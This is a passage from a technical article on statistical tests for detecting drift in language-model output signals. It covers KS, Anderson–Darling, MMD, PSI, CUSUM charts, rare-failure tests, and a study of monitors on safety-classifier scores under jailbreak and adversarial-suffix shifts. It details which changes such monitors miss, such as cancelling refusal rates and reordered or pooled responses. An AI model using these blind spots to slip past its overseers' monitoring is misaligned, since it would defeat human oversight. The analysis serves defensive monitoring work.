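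The KS distance is zero only when two distributions are identical, so with enough data the test detects any fixed difference, though not necessarily all differences equally well. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) show in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* that even a test whose errors vanish with unlimited data cannot guarantee its performance at any fixed sample size without assumptions about the distributions.

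KS is weakest in the tails. Where the baseline curve has height $p$, random variation in the gap has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is largest in the middle of the curve and almost zero at the ends. KS applies one threshold everywhere, which has to be high enough to allow for the noise in the middle.

Suppose a fault moves 1.9 per cent of responses, drawn evenly from the whole range, to scores below −3. Among 1,000 responses, the number below −3 rises from about 1 to about 20, far more than chance would explain. But the gap between the curves is only 0.019, less than half the critical value of 0.043.

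Two older tests use the same curves but add up the squared gaps instead of taking the largest. The Cramér–von Mises statistic gives equal weight to every part of the baseline distribution:

$$W^2 = n\int (F_w - F_0)^2\, dF_0.$$

A moderate gap that extends over much of the curve counts for more here than it does in KS, so the test usually detects a plain shift with fewer responses. The Anderson–Darling statistic divides each squared gap by a measure of the noise at that point:

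$$A^2 = n\int \frac{(F_w - F_0)^2}{F_0(1-F_0)}\, dF_0.$$

The denominator is 0.25 at the middle of the curve and about 0.00135 at a score of −3, so a gap of the same size has about 185 times the weight at −3. In the example of 1,000 responses, the expected Anderson–Darling statistic is at least 3, above its critical value of 2.49, while the expected Cramér–von Mises statistic is about 0.28, below its critical value of 0.46. Anderson–Darling is the better of the two for a signal whose failures appear as rare extreme scores.

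None of these tests takes account of how extreme the extreme values are. If 1 per cent of replies grow from 2,000 tokens to 20,000, and both lengths lie beyond everything in the baseline, the KS distance does not change. The Wasserstein distance (also called the earth mover's distance) does include the size of the move. For a single number it is the area between the two cumulative curves:

$$W_1 = \int |F_w(x) - F_0(x)|\, dx.$$

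The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In Case 1 it is 0.3, and the longer replies add 180 tokens to it. It is easy to interpret because it is in the signal's own units, but like the mean, it is noisy when the tail is long. A few very long replies can change it by chance, so its threshold depends on the shape of the baseline.

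### Binned counts

Many monitoring dashboards divide the signal into bins and compare the share of responses in each. The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, is

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the baseline share in bin $i$ and $q_i$ the recent share. An empty bin makes the index infinite, so software usually adds a small constant to each share. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

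$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}.$$

Both indices miss any change that happens inside a bin. Under a common rule of thumb, a PSI under 0.1 is stable and one over 0.25 is a major change, regardless of the number of responses. For Case 1, two bins split at zero give a true PSI of 0.057. Finer bins can raise it to at most 0.09, so Case 1 would count as stable even after a million responses. With small samples, PSI can exceed 0.1 even when behaviour hasn't changed. If the window and the baseline each hold 100 responses in ten bins, random variation alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18. An operator who uses PSI should set its threshold using samples of the same size from unchanged data.

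Bins also fail for embeddings, because the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten bins along each of 300 dimensions would make $10^{300}$ cells, nearly all of them empty. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using clusters as bins. The method groups the baseline embeddings into $k$ clusters and records the share of texts in each. It then assigns each new text to the nearest cluster centre and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new shares.

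They tested the method on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews, creating drift in the first two by changing the mix of categories. More clusters made the method more sensitive, but the gains were small beyond 6 to 10. That range may be better for detecting changes in broad topics than subtle changes in how a model responds. The method can also miss a new kind of text, since it assigns every text to an existing cluster, however far it is from the centre. If the new texts fall into the old clusters in the old proportions, the divergence stays at zero.

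### MMD: comparing similarities

KS needs values that can be put in order, and there is no natural way to order vectors. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only a measure of similarity between two items, called a kernel. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far apart two items can be and still count as similar. If $x$ and $x'$ are two independent items from the baseline and $y$ and $y'$ two recent ones, then

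$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the third subtracts the similarity between the groups. In Case 1, with $\sigma = 1$, the average similarity is 0.577 for two scores from the same group and 0.569 for two from different groups, so the squared MMD is about 0.017. A detector estimates these averages from all available pairs. To set a threshold, it can repeatedly split baseline items at random into two groups and measure how large the statistic gets by chance.

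Gretton and colleagues define MMD more generally as the largest difference that any function in a given family produces between two groups' averages. The KS and Wasserstein distances fit the same definition with other families. KS uses step functions, which count the responses below a cut-off, and Wasserstein uses functions whose output never changes by more than their input does. A mean-shift detector uses only one function, the signal itself.

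The differences MMD can detect depend on the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. Gretton and colleagues note that with a polynomial kernel of degree two, it cannot distinguish two distributions that have the same mean and variance but different kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are).

Bandwidth matters too. If $\sigma$ is very small, no two items count as similar and the estimate is mostly noise. If $\sigma$ is very large, the kernel is close to $1 - \lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. Substituting this into the formula leaves

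$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\lVert \mu_x - \mu_y\rVert^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the two means. With a wide enough bandwidth, MMD therefore becomes a mean-shift detector. The usual compromise, the median heuristic, sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between pairs of items. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) cites a finding that the test's power does not depend on the bandwidth once it exceeds that median. The approximation above suggests that this can hold for a shift in the mean but not for a pure change in spread, which a very wide kernel barely registers.

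MMD takes a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. A baseline of 5,000 items contains about 12.5 million pairs. The detector can compute those once and store the result, but it still has to compare each new response with all 5,000 baseline items. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* (Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues, 2022) reduces the computation for long streams with an approximation whose memory use grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length.

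*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) uses nearest neighbours instead. It pools the two samples and counts how often the nearest neighbours of a reference item are also reference items. A high count means that the samples have separated. The test ran faster than MMD on large samples, but they designed it to detect hallucinations by comparing a prompt with the response. Its main computational saving over older neighbour tests comes when the reference sample is the smaller one, but in drift monitoring the baseline is usually larger than the window.

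### What embeddings add and what they cost

Embeddings let a detector look for changes in content that no single score captures. Seldon's *Text drift detection on IMDB movie reviews*, a guide to the company's drift-detection software, warns that the choice of embedding strongly affects which kinds of drift a detector finds. No method in this section can distinguish two texts that have the same embedding. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) favours the monitored model's own internal representations, since a separate embedding model might represent the text differently from the monitored model. An operator who uses a model through an API usually cannot access these internal representations.

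*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows that the power of MMD and similar tests falls polynomially as dimensions are added, provided the added dimensions do not also make the two distributions easier to tell apart. The paper traces the once common belief that these tests cope well with many dimensions to several misconceptions. One is that if a statistic is easy to estimate in high dimensions, it must also be easy to tell whether its true value is zero.

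Suppose the shift of 0.3 in Case 1 occurs in one dimension of an embedding, and the other 767 dimensions are independent, equally variable and unchanged. MMD with a wide bandwidth amounts to a test on the length of the mean difference, so random variation in all 768 dimensions obscures the shift. This test needs more than 700 responses to detect the change half the time, compared with 43 for a test of the shifted dimension alone. It should need fewer on real embeddings, because their dimensions overlap heavily. Gupta and colleagues found that drift sensitivity largely stopped improving at around 256 dimensions.

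### Kernel CUSUM

*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) introduced Kernel CUSUM, a detector that compares whole distributions and accumulates the evidence over time instead of using a sliding window.

The detector stores a baseline sample. For every two new responses $y$ and $y'$, it draws two stored items $x$ and $x'$ and computes

$$h = k(x,x') + k(y,y') - k(x,y') - k(x',y).$$

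The average of $h$ is the squared MMD, so it is zero while behaviour is normal and, with a Gaussian kernel, positive after any change. The detector then applies the familiar CUSUM rule with an allowance $a$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + h_t - a).$$

The sum tends to rise when the squared MMD exceeds $a$, so the operator can set $a$ to the smallest squared distance worth detecting without specifying what form the change will take.

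This version needs very little computation but a lot of data. In Case 1, with a bandwidth of 1, $h$ has an average of 0.017 and a standard deviation of about 0.54. Even a single test on the average of $h$ would need more than 5,000 responses to detect the shift half the time, mainly because each response is used in only one small comparison. The MMD-CUSUM test in *Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes* (2023) uses the data better by comparing each block of new values with the entire baseline sample, but it needs more computation.

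### Leong's comparison on safety classifiers

Leong tested a sliding-window KS monitor on the scores of four safety classifiers: DeBERTa (86 million parameters), Text-Moderation (86 million), Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks from public collections. The first 100 or 200 scores served as the baseline, and the sliding window was the same length. Leong tested each classifier on five kinds of shift with two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 runs.

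To set the alarm threshold, he recorded the largest KS distance on each of 50 unchanged streams and took the 97th percentile. A run counted as a control-validated detection if the alarm came after the shift and a paired unchanged stream raised none. The monitor achieved this in 694 of 800 runs (86.8 per cent). It eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream, and the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. In 68 of them the alarm came before the shift, and in 45 the paired stream raised one, including 7 runs where both happened. The paired streams shared prompts with the calibration data, so the measured false-alarm rates of 2.0 to 9.5 per cent are not an independent check.

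The mean detection delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. After 40 prompts, 60 per cent of the shorter window still held old scores, so even a complete change in the scores would produce a true KS distance of at most 0.4, and Case 1 would produce less than 0.05. The monitor was therefore detecting very large shifts.

Leong built the data with a harmless baseline and mostly harmful shifted prompts, so the classifiers' scores should have changed sharply. The results show how quickly the monitor detects a new mix of requests, but not whether it would detect a classifier becoming less accurate or a language model responding differently to the same requests.

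The delay depended on both the classifier and the shift. These averages, in prompts, combine the two window sizes:

| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Mixed language | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long wrapper | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

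Prompts with an adversarial suffix (a string of tokens meant to fool a classifier) took the longest to detect with DeBERTa but the shortest time with Llama Guard 3, so a delay measured on one classifier does not reliably predict the delay on another. Some rows also need caution because the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the entire harmful passage from 200 of the 300 "long wrapper" examples. In a reviewed sample, 14 to 20 per cent of the paraphrases were refusals by the model asked to write them.

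A smaller experiment compared KS with the betting test on the mean on 120 streams, with the same 500 baseline scores for both. KS detected the shift after 27.5 prompts on average and the betting test after 35.7, and KS was faster in 8 of the 12 combinations of classifier and shift. This does not conflict with the arithmetic for Case 1, because the shifts here were far larger, the scores were far from normal, and a betting test also has to estimate from the data how much to bet.

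An earlier version of the preprint reached the opposite conclusion for weaker shifts, because KS had only 100 baseline scores while the betting test had 500. When 30 per cent of the later prompts came from the shifted set, KS detected the shift in 4 of 10 streams with the smaller baseline and in all 10 with the larger one. Leong withdrew the earlier claim, one of nineteen corrections in the current version. The list of errors makes the work easier to judge, but the preprint has a single author and its exact figures need independent replication.

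He also ran MMD on the classifiers' embeddings, and it detected all 120 shifted streams. Every alarm came at 100 prompts, the earliest possible point, because the program examined only full windows that began at the shift. KS could raise an alarm while its window still held a mixture of old and new scores, so the delays cannot show which detector is faster. On unchanged windows, MMD raised false alarms in 3 of 30 for Llama Guard 3, 1 of 30 for each of the two small classifiers, and none of 30 for ShieldGemma.

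## Changes that leave the mean where it was

A change can affect every response and still leave the signal's average unchanged if the increases and decreases cancel out. They rarely cancel exactly, but when they nearly do, the remaining shift is hard to detect with a test of the mean. Such a test needs about 9,600 responses to have a 50% chance of detecting a net shift of 0.02 standard deviations.

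Such changes can have ordinary causes. An operator might raise the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. The same request could then get an excellent answer one time and a poor one the next. A router might start sending easy requests to a model that writes about 50 tokens and hard ones to a model that writes about 550, splitting response lengths into two groups. If the old model always wrote about 300 tokens and half the requests count as easy, the average length stays the same. Further training on common tasks might improve answers that were already good and worsen those that were already weak. A rewritten system prompt might help users who write in English and hinder those who write in Spanish.

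Different causes can look the same in the pooled signal. In case 2, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5. This can happen if every score moves 50% farther from the mean, so that good answers improve and bad ones worsen. It can also happen if the model becomes less consistent, adding random variation with a standard deviation of about 1.12 to every score. To tell the two apart, the operator would have to send the same prompts repeatedly and measure how much the scores for each prompt vary.

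### Cases 2 and 4

The test of the mean keeps its threshold of $1.96/\sqrt n$ from Case 1. If the true mean is still zero but the standard deviation has become $\sigma$, the chance of an alarm is

$$2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

The window size $n$ cancels out, so larger windows do not help, as with the Shewhart chart when the spread doubled. In any large window, the chance is 19 per cent for Case 2 and about 22 per cent for Case 4, whose standard deviation is 1.58. A test that re-estimated the standard deviation from each window would reduce both figures to about 5 per cent, the rate for unchanged behaviour.

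The KS distance is above zero in both cases. This table gives the share of scores at or below five points, with the gap from the baseline in brackets.

| Score | Baseline | Case 2 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.001 | 0.023 (+0.021) | 0.041 (+0.039) |
| −1.21 | 0.113 | 0.210 (+0.097) | 0.109 (−0.004) |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 (0) | 0.425 (−0.075) |
| 0.29 | 0.614 | 0.577 (−0.038) | 0.535 (−0.079) |
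| 1.21 | 0.887 | 0.790 (−0.097) | 0.838 (−0.049) |

In Case 2 the two cumulative curves cross at zero and are furthest apart where the two bell curves have equal height. Setting the heights equal gives

$$x = \pm\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\sigma}{\sigma^2-1}} \approx \pm 1.21,$$

and the gap there is

$$D = \Phi(1.208) - \Phi(0.805) \approx 0.097.$$

With a fully known baseline, the critical value of $1.36/\sqrt n$ falls to this level at $n = (1.36/0.0968)^2 \approx 197$ responses.

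In Case 4, 96 per cent of scores have risen by 0.25 and the other 4 per cent lie far below everything else. Over the middle of the range the gap is therefore

$$\Phi(x) - 0.96\,\Phi(x-0.25) - 0.04,$$

which is largest at $x \approx 0.29$, where it equals 0.079. The requirement is $(1.36/0.0788)^2 \approx 298$ responses. As in Case 1, the test detects each change more often than not at these sizes.

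The largest gap in Case 4 comes from the many answers that got slightly better. The failures open a gap of only about 0.04 at the low end, and they narrow the one in the middle. An operator who responded to the alarm by reading answers with scores near 0.29, where the gap is largest, would find nothing wrong.

Real baselines are samples, which raises both requirements. They become about 206 and 317 responses with 5,000 baseline scores, and about 326 and 738 with 500. A sliding window of 100 responses is too short in either case, because its single-test critical value is at least 0.136, well above both distances.

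### Delays in control-chart simulations

These calculations concern one test on a fixed sample. For continuous monitoring, the best evidence on changes that leave the mean the same comes from simulations in industrial statistics. In *An Approach to Statistical Process Control*, Conover, Tercero-Gómez and Cordero-Franco (2019) note that CUSUM and EWMA were designed for small, persistent changes in location, and use squared scores to look for changes in spread. Most early charts that assumed no particular distribution also detected only changes in location.

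In 2012, Ross and Adams presented two charts for detecting arbitrary changes, one built on the KS statistic and the other on Cramér–von Mises. After each new value, the chart splits the stream at every possible change point and computes the statistic between the values before and after the split. It raises an alarm when the largest statistic passes a limit. The search is slow, but the operator doesn't have to choose a window length.

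Ross and Adams recommended the Cramér–von Mises version as usually better than the KS version. *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes* (Li, 2017) therefore left out the KS version and compared the Cramér–von Mises version with two other charts. The first, the Lepage chart, uses the same search with a statistic that combines a rank test for location with a rank test for spread.

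The second was a new adaptive CUSUM. It divides the baseline distribution into 20 equally likely bins and orders them from low to high to detect mean shifts, and from the centre outwards to detect changes in spread. For each order, the chart accumulates log-likelihood ratios as an ordinary CUSUM does, but it estimates the unknown distribution after the change from the values since the sum was last at zero. The alarm depends on the largest of four sums, tuned to a higher mean, a lower mean, a wider spread and a narrower spread.

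All the charts had an average run length of 500 when there was no change. The table gives mean delays over 10,000 simulated streams in which the change came after 300 normal values. The baseline is normal in the first six rows. The last column shows the adaptive CUSUM restricted to the low-to-high order.

| Change | Cramér–von Mises | Lepage | Adaptive CUSUM | Low-to-high order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
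| Mean up by 0.25 | 164.0 | 227.9 | 172.7 | 144.4 |
| Mean up by 0.5 | 38.3 | 49.6 | 37.8 | 32.7 |
| Mean up by 1 | 10.8 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 10.9 |
| Spread × 1.5 (Case 2) | 131.9 | 34.6 | 34.2 | 94.9 |
| Spread × 2 | 46.9 | 13.2 | 14.6 | 31.3 |
| Spread × 0.5 | 102.6 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| Flat to peaked, same mean | 60.3 | 22.1 | 14.8 | 37.4 |
| Peaked to flat, same mean | 30.6 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 21.2 |
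| Skewed signal, mean up by half | 20.9 | 27.3 | 21.9 | 19.0 |

The last two columns compare the restricted adaptive CUSUM with the full one, which monitors spread as well as the mean. The full chart takes 15 to 20 per cent longer to detect the three mean shifts in a normal signal, but it detects Case 2 almost three times as fast. Specialising in spread instead has a much larger drawback. A version that used only the centre-outward order detected Case 2 after 31 values, slightly sooner than the full chart, but needed 414 to detect a mean shift of half a standard deviation.

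The Cramér–von Mises chart took almost four times as long as the Lepage chart to detect the change in Case 2. The gap between the curves explains much of this. Multiplying the spread by 1.5 produces the same KS distance as a mean shift of about 0.24, and the Cramér–von Mises chart's delay of 132 values for that change in spread is of the same order as its delay of 164 for a mean shift of 0.25. The Lepage and adaptive charts are faster because part of their statistic is designed to detect changes in spread. The Lepage chart is slower on small mean shifts, and its delay for a shift of 0.5 is about 30 per cent longer than the Cramér–von Mises chart's.

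A short history delays detection more than a poor choice of chart does. When the change came after only 50 values, the adaptive CUSUM took 145 values to detect Case 2 and 159 to detect a mean shift of 0.5, roughly four times as long as with the longer history. Heavy tails also slow detection. With 300 values before the change, the chart's delay in detecting a 1.5-fold increase in spread rose from 34 values with a normal baseline to 66 with a heavy-tailed one.

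Li's 2017 simulations used independent values from continuous distributions. Judge scores on a five-grade scale have many ties, so these delays are only a guide to how the charts rank. They would all be longer at the lower false-alarm rates that most products need.

### A change in an agent's mix of actions

An agent, a model that carries out a task by choosing actions, can also change its behaviour without changing the monitored mean. An operator might monitor the share of actions that are prohibited, which is the mean of a flag that is 1 for a prohibited action and 0 otherwise. That share stays the same if the agent takes its permitted actions in a different order.

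*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) compared the two ways of monitoring in a simulation. Each step produced 400 decisions spread over eight categories, one of them prohibited. A distributional indicator measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the observed and expected mixes of decisions, while a second monitor tracked only the prohibited share. The researchers set both thresholds so that at most 5 per cent of unchanged episodes raised an alarm. They defined a violation as a prohibited share above 10 per cent and measured how long before it each alarm came.

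The median lead time was 65 steps for the distributional indicator and 12 for the prohibited share. The researchers designed the drift so that the distribution moved first. For 70 steps, probability shifted only among the permitted categories, so the second monitor had nothing to detect until the prohibited share began to rise. The 53-step difference therefore depends heavily on the length chosen for that phase, and the researchers say the result does not show that the distributional indicator is better in general.

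The simulation did not include a language model. Its episodes were either unchanged or ended in a violation, so none had a harmless change in the mix of permitted actions. A real agent's mix of actions can change because users bring it different work, and the simulation cannot measure how many early warnings would not be followed by a violation.

The advantage also came from the choice of signal. The prohibited flag merges seven categories into one, so no detector applied to it could distinguish them.

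### Gradual drift in simulated walking agents

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, compared detectors that track the average, the variance and the upper percentiles on gradual drift. The study's agents controlled bodies in a physics simulator and were not language models. A second network predicted what each agent would observe next, and the detectors monitored the squared error of that prediction.

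Each run began with 300 normal steps, after which Hong added a gradually growing error to the agent's velocity observations. One detector tracked an exponentially weighted running average of the prediction error, another tracked the variance of the last 50 errors, and the third counted errors above the 95th or 99th percentile of the baseline. All three almost never raised an alarm below some rate of drift, but almost always did slightly above it.

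The most sensitive variance detector responded to the slowest drift. Hong did not match the detectors' false-alarm rates, so this result does not show that variance is the better statistic. In one of the four environments, detectors raised false alarms in 12 to 44 per cent of runs. Hong also reports that CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95 per cent of runs without drift, which he attributes to a prediction error that wanders even under normal conditions.

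When the added error rose and fell in a regular cycle, all three detectors missed it at every strength tested. Hong explains that positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle, so the signal contains no trace of the drift. That explanation seems incomplete, since the prediction error is squared and squared deviations do not cancel. The cyclical drift was also much smaller than the steady drift. At a setting of 0.01, it never exceeded 0.01, while the steady drift reached 7 by the end of a run. The experiment does show that monitoring the variance or a percentile instead of the average does not help when the change barely affects the signal.

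### Changes that neither kind of detector can see

A distribution does not record the order in which values arrive. *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (Wu, 2025) gives the example of two sequences of five flags, 10101 and 01110. Both contain three 1s, so they have the same mean and distribution, and the KS distance between them is zero. But the 1s form three separate runs in the first sequence and a single run in the second.

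The order of responses can matter a lot to users. Suppose 10 of every 100 responses are refusals. If they occur at random, they form about nine separate runs on average, but if a fault on one server produces all ten in succession, they form a single run, and one customer may receive them all. Over the full 100 responses, the average and the distribution are the same in both cases. A CUSUM or a much shorter window might react to the cluster, but only because refusals are more frequent over that short stretch.

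Correlation between neighbouring scores causes a similar problem. Suppose half of each score's deviation from the mean begins to carry over into the next score, while the distribution of individual scores stays the same. The standard deviation of a long window's average is then about 1.7 times as large as before, and a test of the mean at the 5 per cent level raises an alarm about 26 per cent of the time. As in Case 2, this rate does not grow with the window, and the alarm does not identify correlation as the cause. To detect a change in the order of the scores, the operator needs a signal that depends on order, such as the number of runs or the product of neighbouring scores.

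Pooling different types of request also hides changes. Suppose traffic is half English and half Spanish, with the same baseline for both. An update raises the English scores by 0.3 and lowers the Spanish scores by 0.3. The pooled mean stays at zero, and the pooled distribution becomes only slightly wider. Its KS distance from the baseline is about 0.011, so a KS test needs around 16,000 responses to reach its critical value, while a test of the mean on either language alone needs 43.

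Opposing changes can cancel completely in a refusal flag. Suppose 10 per cent of requests are harmful, and the model refuses 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of harmless ones. The overall refusal rate is 9.9 per cent. After an update, the model refuses only 45 per cent of harmful requests and 6 per cent of harmless ones. It is now less safe and less useful, but the overall rate is still 9.9 per cent. Because that rate is unchanged, neither kind of detector can detect the change in the pooled flag, however many responses it examines. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their indicator, which may miss harms that do not change the monitored distributions.

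Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, demonstrated the problem on tabular data from a survey of mental health among technology workers. A classifier predicts whether a person has sought treatment, relying heavily on whether they report that their condition interferes with their work. The researchers built a statistical simulation of the survey and weakened the link between interference and treatment in 20 steps, up to a 50 per cent reduction, generating new respondents at each step.

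The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to about 0.69. Over the same steps, the distributions of the two linked variables hardly changed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence for each stayed far below the alert threshold of 0.1, and a monitor that combined the input variables never raised an alarm. The KS test gave one low p-value, 0.004 at the twelfth step, but two variables were tested at 21 settings, so one value that low could easily occur by chance. When the researchers applied the Jensen–Shannon monitor to all 22 inputs, it produced scattered alerts unrelated to the size of the drift.

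The drift was designed to leave the inputs unchanged, so this experiment cannot show how often such changes occur in practice. It does show that a change in the relationship between two quantities can do substantial damage while the distributions stay stable. For a language model, the corresponding precaution is to record the type of request with each score or flag and compare each type with its own baseline.

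## Changes that affect a small share of responses

Many faults affect only a minority of responses. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of how customers might audit model providers, notes that a provider under heavy load may send some requests to a different variant of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a dishonest provider that sends each request to a cheaper model with a fixed probability. A small probability still saves the provider money and is the hardest for an auditor to detect, because nearly all the responses come from the right model.

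The KS test detects some changes that a test of the mean misses, such as a wider spread around the same average. But the mean test is usually better at detecting rare, severe failures, often by a wide margin.

### Why rare failures barely move the KS distance

Let $\varepsilon$ be the contamination rate, $F_0$ the cumulative curve of the baseline and $H$ the curve of the affected responses. The curve of all responses after the change is

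$$F_1 = (1-\varepsilon)F_0 + \varepsilon H, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F_1 - F_0 = \varepsilon\,(H - F_0).$$

The heights of $H$ and $F_0$ both lie between 0 and 1, so they can differ by at most 1, and the KS distance can be at most $\varepsilon$. Once the affected scores lie entirely outside the normal range, making them worse changes nothing. The mean has no such cap. If the affected responses have an average of $\mu_H$ and the baseline an average of $\mu_0$, the overall mean moves by

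$$\varepsilon\,(\mu_H - \mu_0),$$

which keeps growing as the failures become more extreme.

In Case 3, 4 per cent of scores cluster around −6 and the rest stay as they were. The mean moves by 0.04 × 6 = 0.24, and the single test of the mean from Case 1 needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.24}\right)^2 \approx 67$$

responses to detect the change about half the time. The KS distance is 0.0399, just under its cap of 0.04, so the KS test reaches its critical value at

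$$n = \left(\frac{1.36}{0.0399}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}160.$$

The mean test needs about 184 responses to reach 80 per cent power. It would need 136 if every score had fallen by 0.24, but it needs more here because the number of failures varies from sample to sample, which makes the average noisier.

The next table keeps the contamination rate at 4 per cent and varies how far the affected scores fall, in standard deviations. It gives the number of responses at which the expected change equals the critical value, assuming the baseline is normal and fully known.

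| Fall in affected scores | Mean test | KS test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 7,900 |
| 2 | 600 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 270 | 1,500 |
| 6 | 67 | 1,160 |
| 12 | 17 | 1,160 |

In the last row, sample size limits the mean test as it would limit any detector. Half of all samples of 17 responses contain no affected response, so no detector could find the failure in them.

The mean test loses this advantage when the affected scores are easy to distinguish from normal ones but few standard deviations away from them. Suppose response lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 300 tokens. If a bug makes 4 per cent of replies empty, those replies are only one standard deviation below the mean, so the mean test needs 2,400 responses. The KS test needs 1,160 because the KS distance is at its cap. If the bug instead makes 4 per cent of replies run to 3,000 tokens, those replies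 are nine standard deviations above the mean, and the mean test needs only 30 responses while the KS test still needs 1,160. The mean test also fails in Case 4, where small gains elsewhere cancel the same 4 per cent collapse.

A single failure can trigger an alarm from a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, just as one very long reply can. This takes a score below −5.5, which in Case 3 occurs once in 36 responses on average, so the average delay is at most 36 responses. A chart with a higher limit signals only after two or three failures close together.

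### Tests designed for rare effects

Huang (2020), in *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem*, analyses the case in which a small share $\varepsilon$ of one sample has moved by a fixed amount and neither distribution is known in advance. Huang proves that the outcome of the KS test in large samples depends on

$$\sqrt{n}\;\varepsilon\;\sup_t\,\lvert F(t) - F(t-\mu)\rvert,$$

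where $\mu$ is the size of the move. If this quantity grows without limit, the test detects the change almost surely. If it shrinks to zero, the test becomes useless, however large $\mu$ is. Halving the contamination rate therefore quadruples the number of responses that KS needs.

Among $n$ responses, KS detects a change only if it affects roughly $1.36\sqrt n$ of them, which is 136 in a sample of 10,000. The mean test detects a change only if the affected scores' total displacement exceeds $1.96\sqrt n$, which takes about 33 failures at −6 in the same sample. A sample with 20 such failures would probably pass both tests, although about 20 scores would lie below −4, where we would expect 0.3 under the baseline.

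Huang obtains a similar result for the Wilcoxon test, which looks for a shift in location using only the order of the values. With a large baseline sample, it needs about 800 responses for Case 3, which is much closer to the figure for KS than to that for the mean test. The mean test does well because it uses the size of each failure, which both rank-based tests ignore, and not simply because it looks for a shift in location.

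Higher criticism is a test designed for rare effects. Like KS, it finds the largest gap between two cumulative curves, but it first divides each gap by the amount of noise expected at that point:

$$\mathrm{HC} = \sup_t \sqrt{\frac{mn}{m+n}}\;\frac{F_w(t) - F_b(t)}{\sqrt{\bar F(t)\,[1-\bar F(t)]}}.$$

$F_w$ is the window's curve, $F_b$ is the curve of a baseline sample with $m$ values, and $\bar F$ is the curve of the two samples combined. This version tests for falls. Higher criticism is closely related to the Anderson–Darling statistic, which sums the noise-adjusted gaps instead of taking the largest. Huang shows that, for normal signals and several related shapes, higher criticism succeeds in large samples wherever the likelihood-ratio test, which requires knowing both distributions, can. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) explains that KS does not, because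 the noise in its gaps is uneven.

These theorems concern samples of unlimited size, but simulations with finite samples give similar results. *Non-asymptotic detection of two-component mixtures with unknown means* (2013) compared several tests at contamination rates from 5 to 45 per cent. When the affected share was small for the sample size, higher criticism did well and KS did badly. As the share grew, higher criticism lost power relative to the paper's new test. Higher criticism is therefore a useful addition to other detectors for catching rare faults, but a poor choice as the only one.

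### The limit set by the baseline sample

The figures for Case 3 assume a fully known baseline. With a sample of $m$ baseline values and a window of $n$, the critical value of a single KS test at the 5 per cent level is about

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac1n + \frac1m}.$$

As the window size $n$ grows, $1/n$ approaches zero, but $1/m$ stays fixed because the baseline size $m$ does not change. With 500 baseline values, the critical value therefore never falls below $1.36/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.061$. The true KS distance cannot exceed the share of responses that a fault affects, so if that share is less than about 6 per cent, the true distance stays below the critical value however long the window is. The test can then raise an alarm only if sampling error increases the measured distance.

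| Baseline values | Smallest share KS can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6% |
| 500 | 6.1% |
| 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% |

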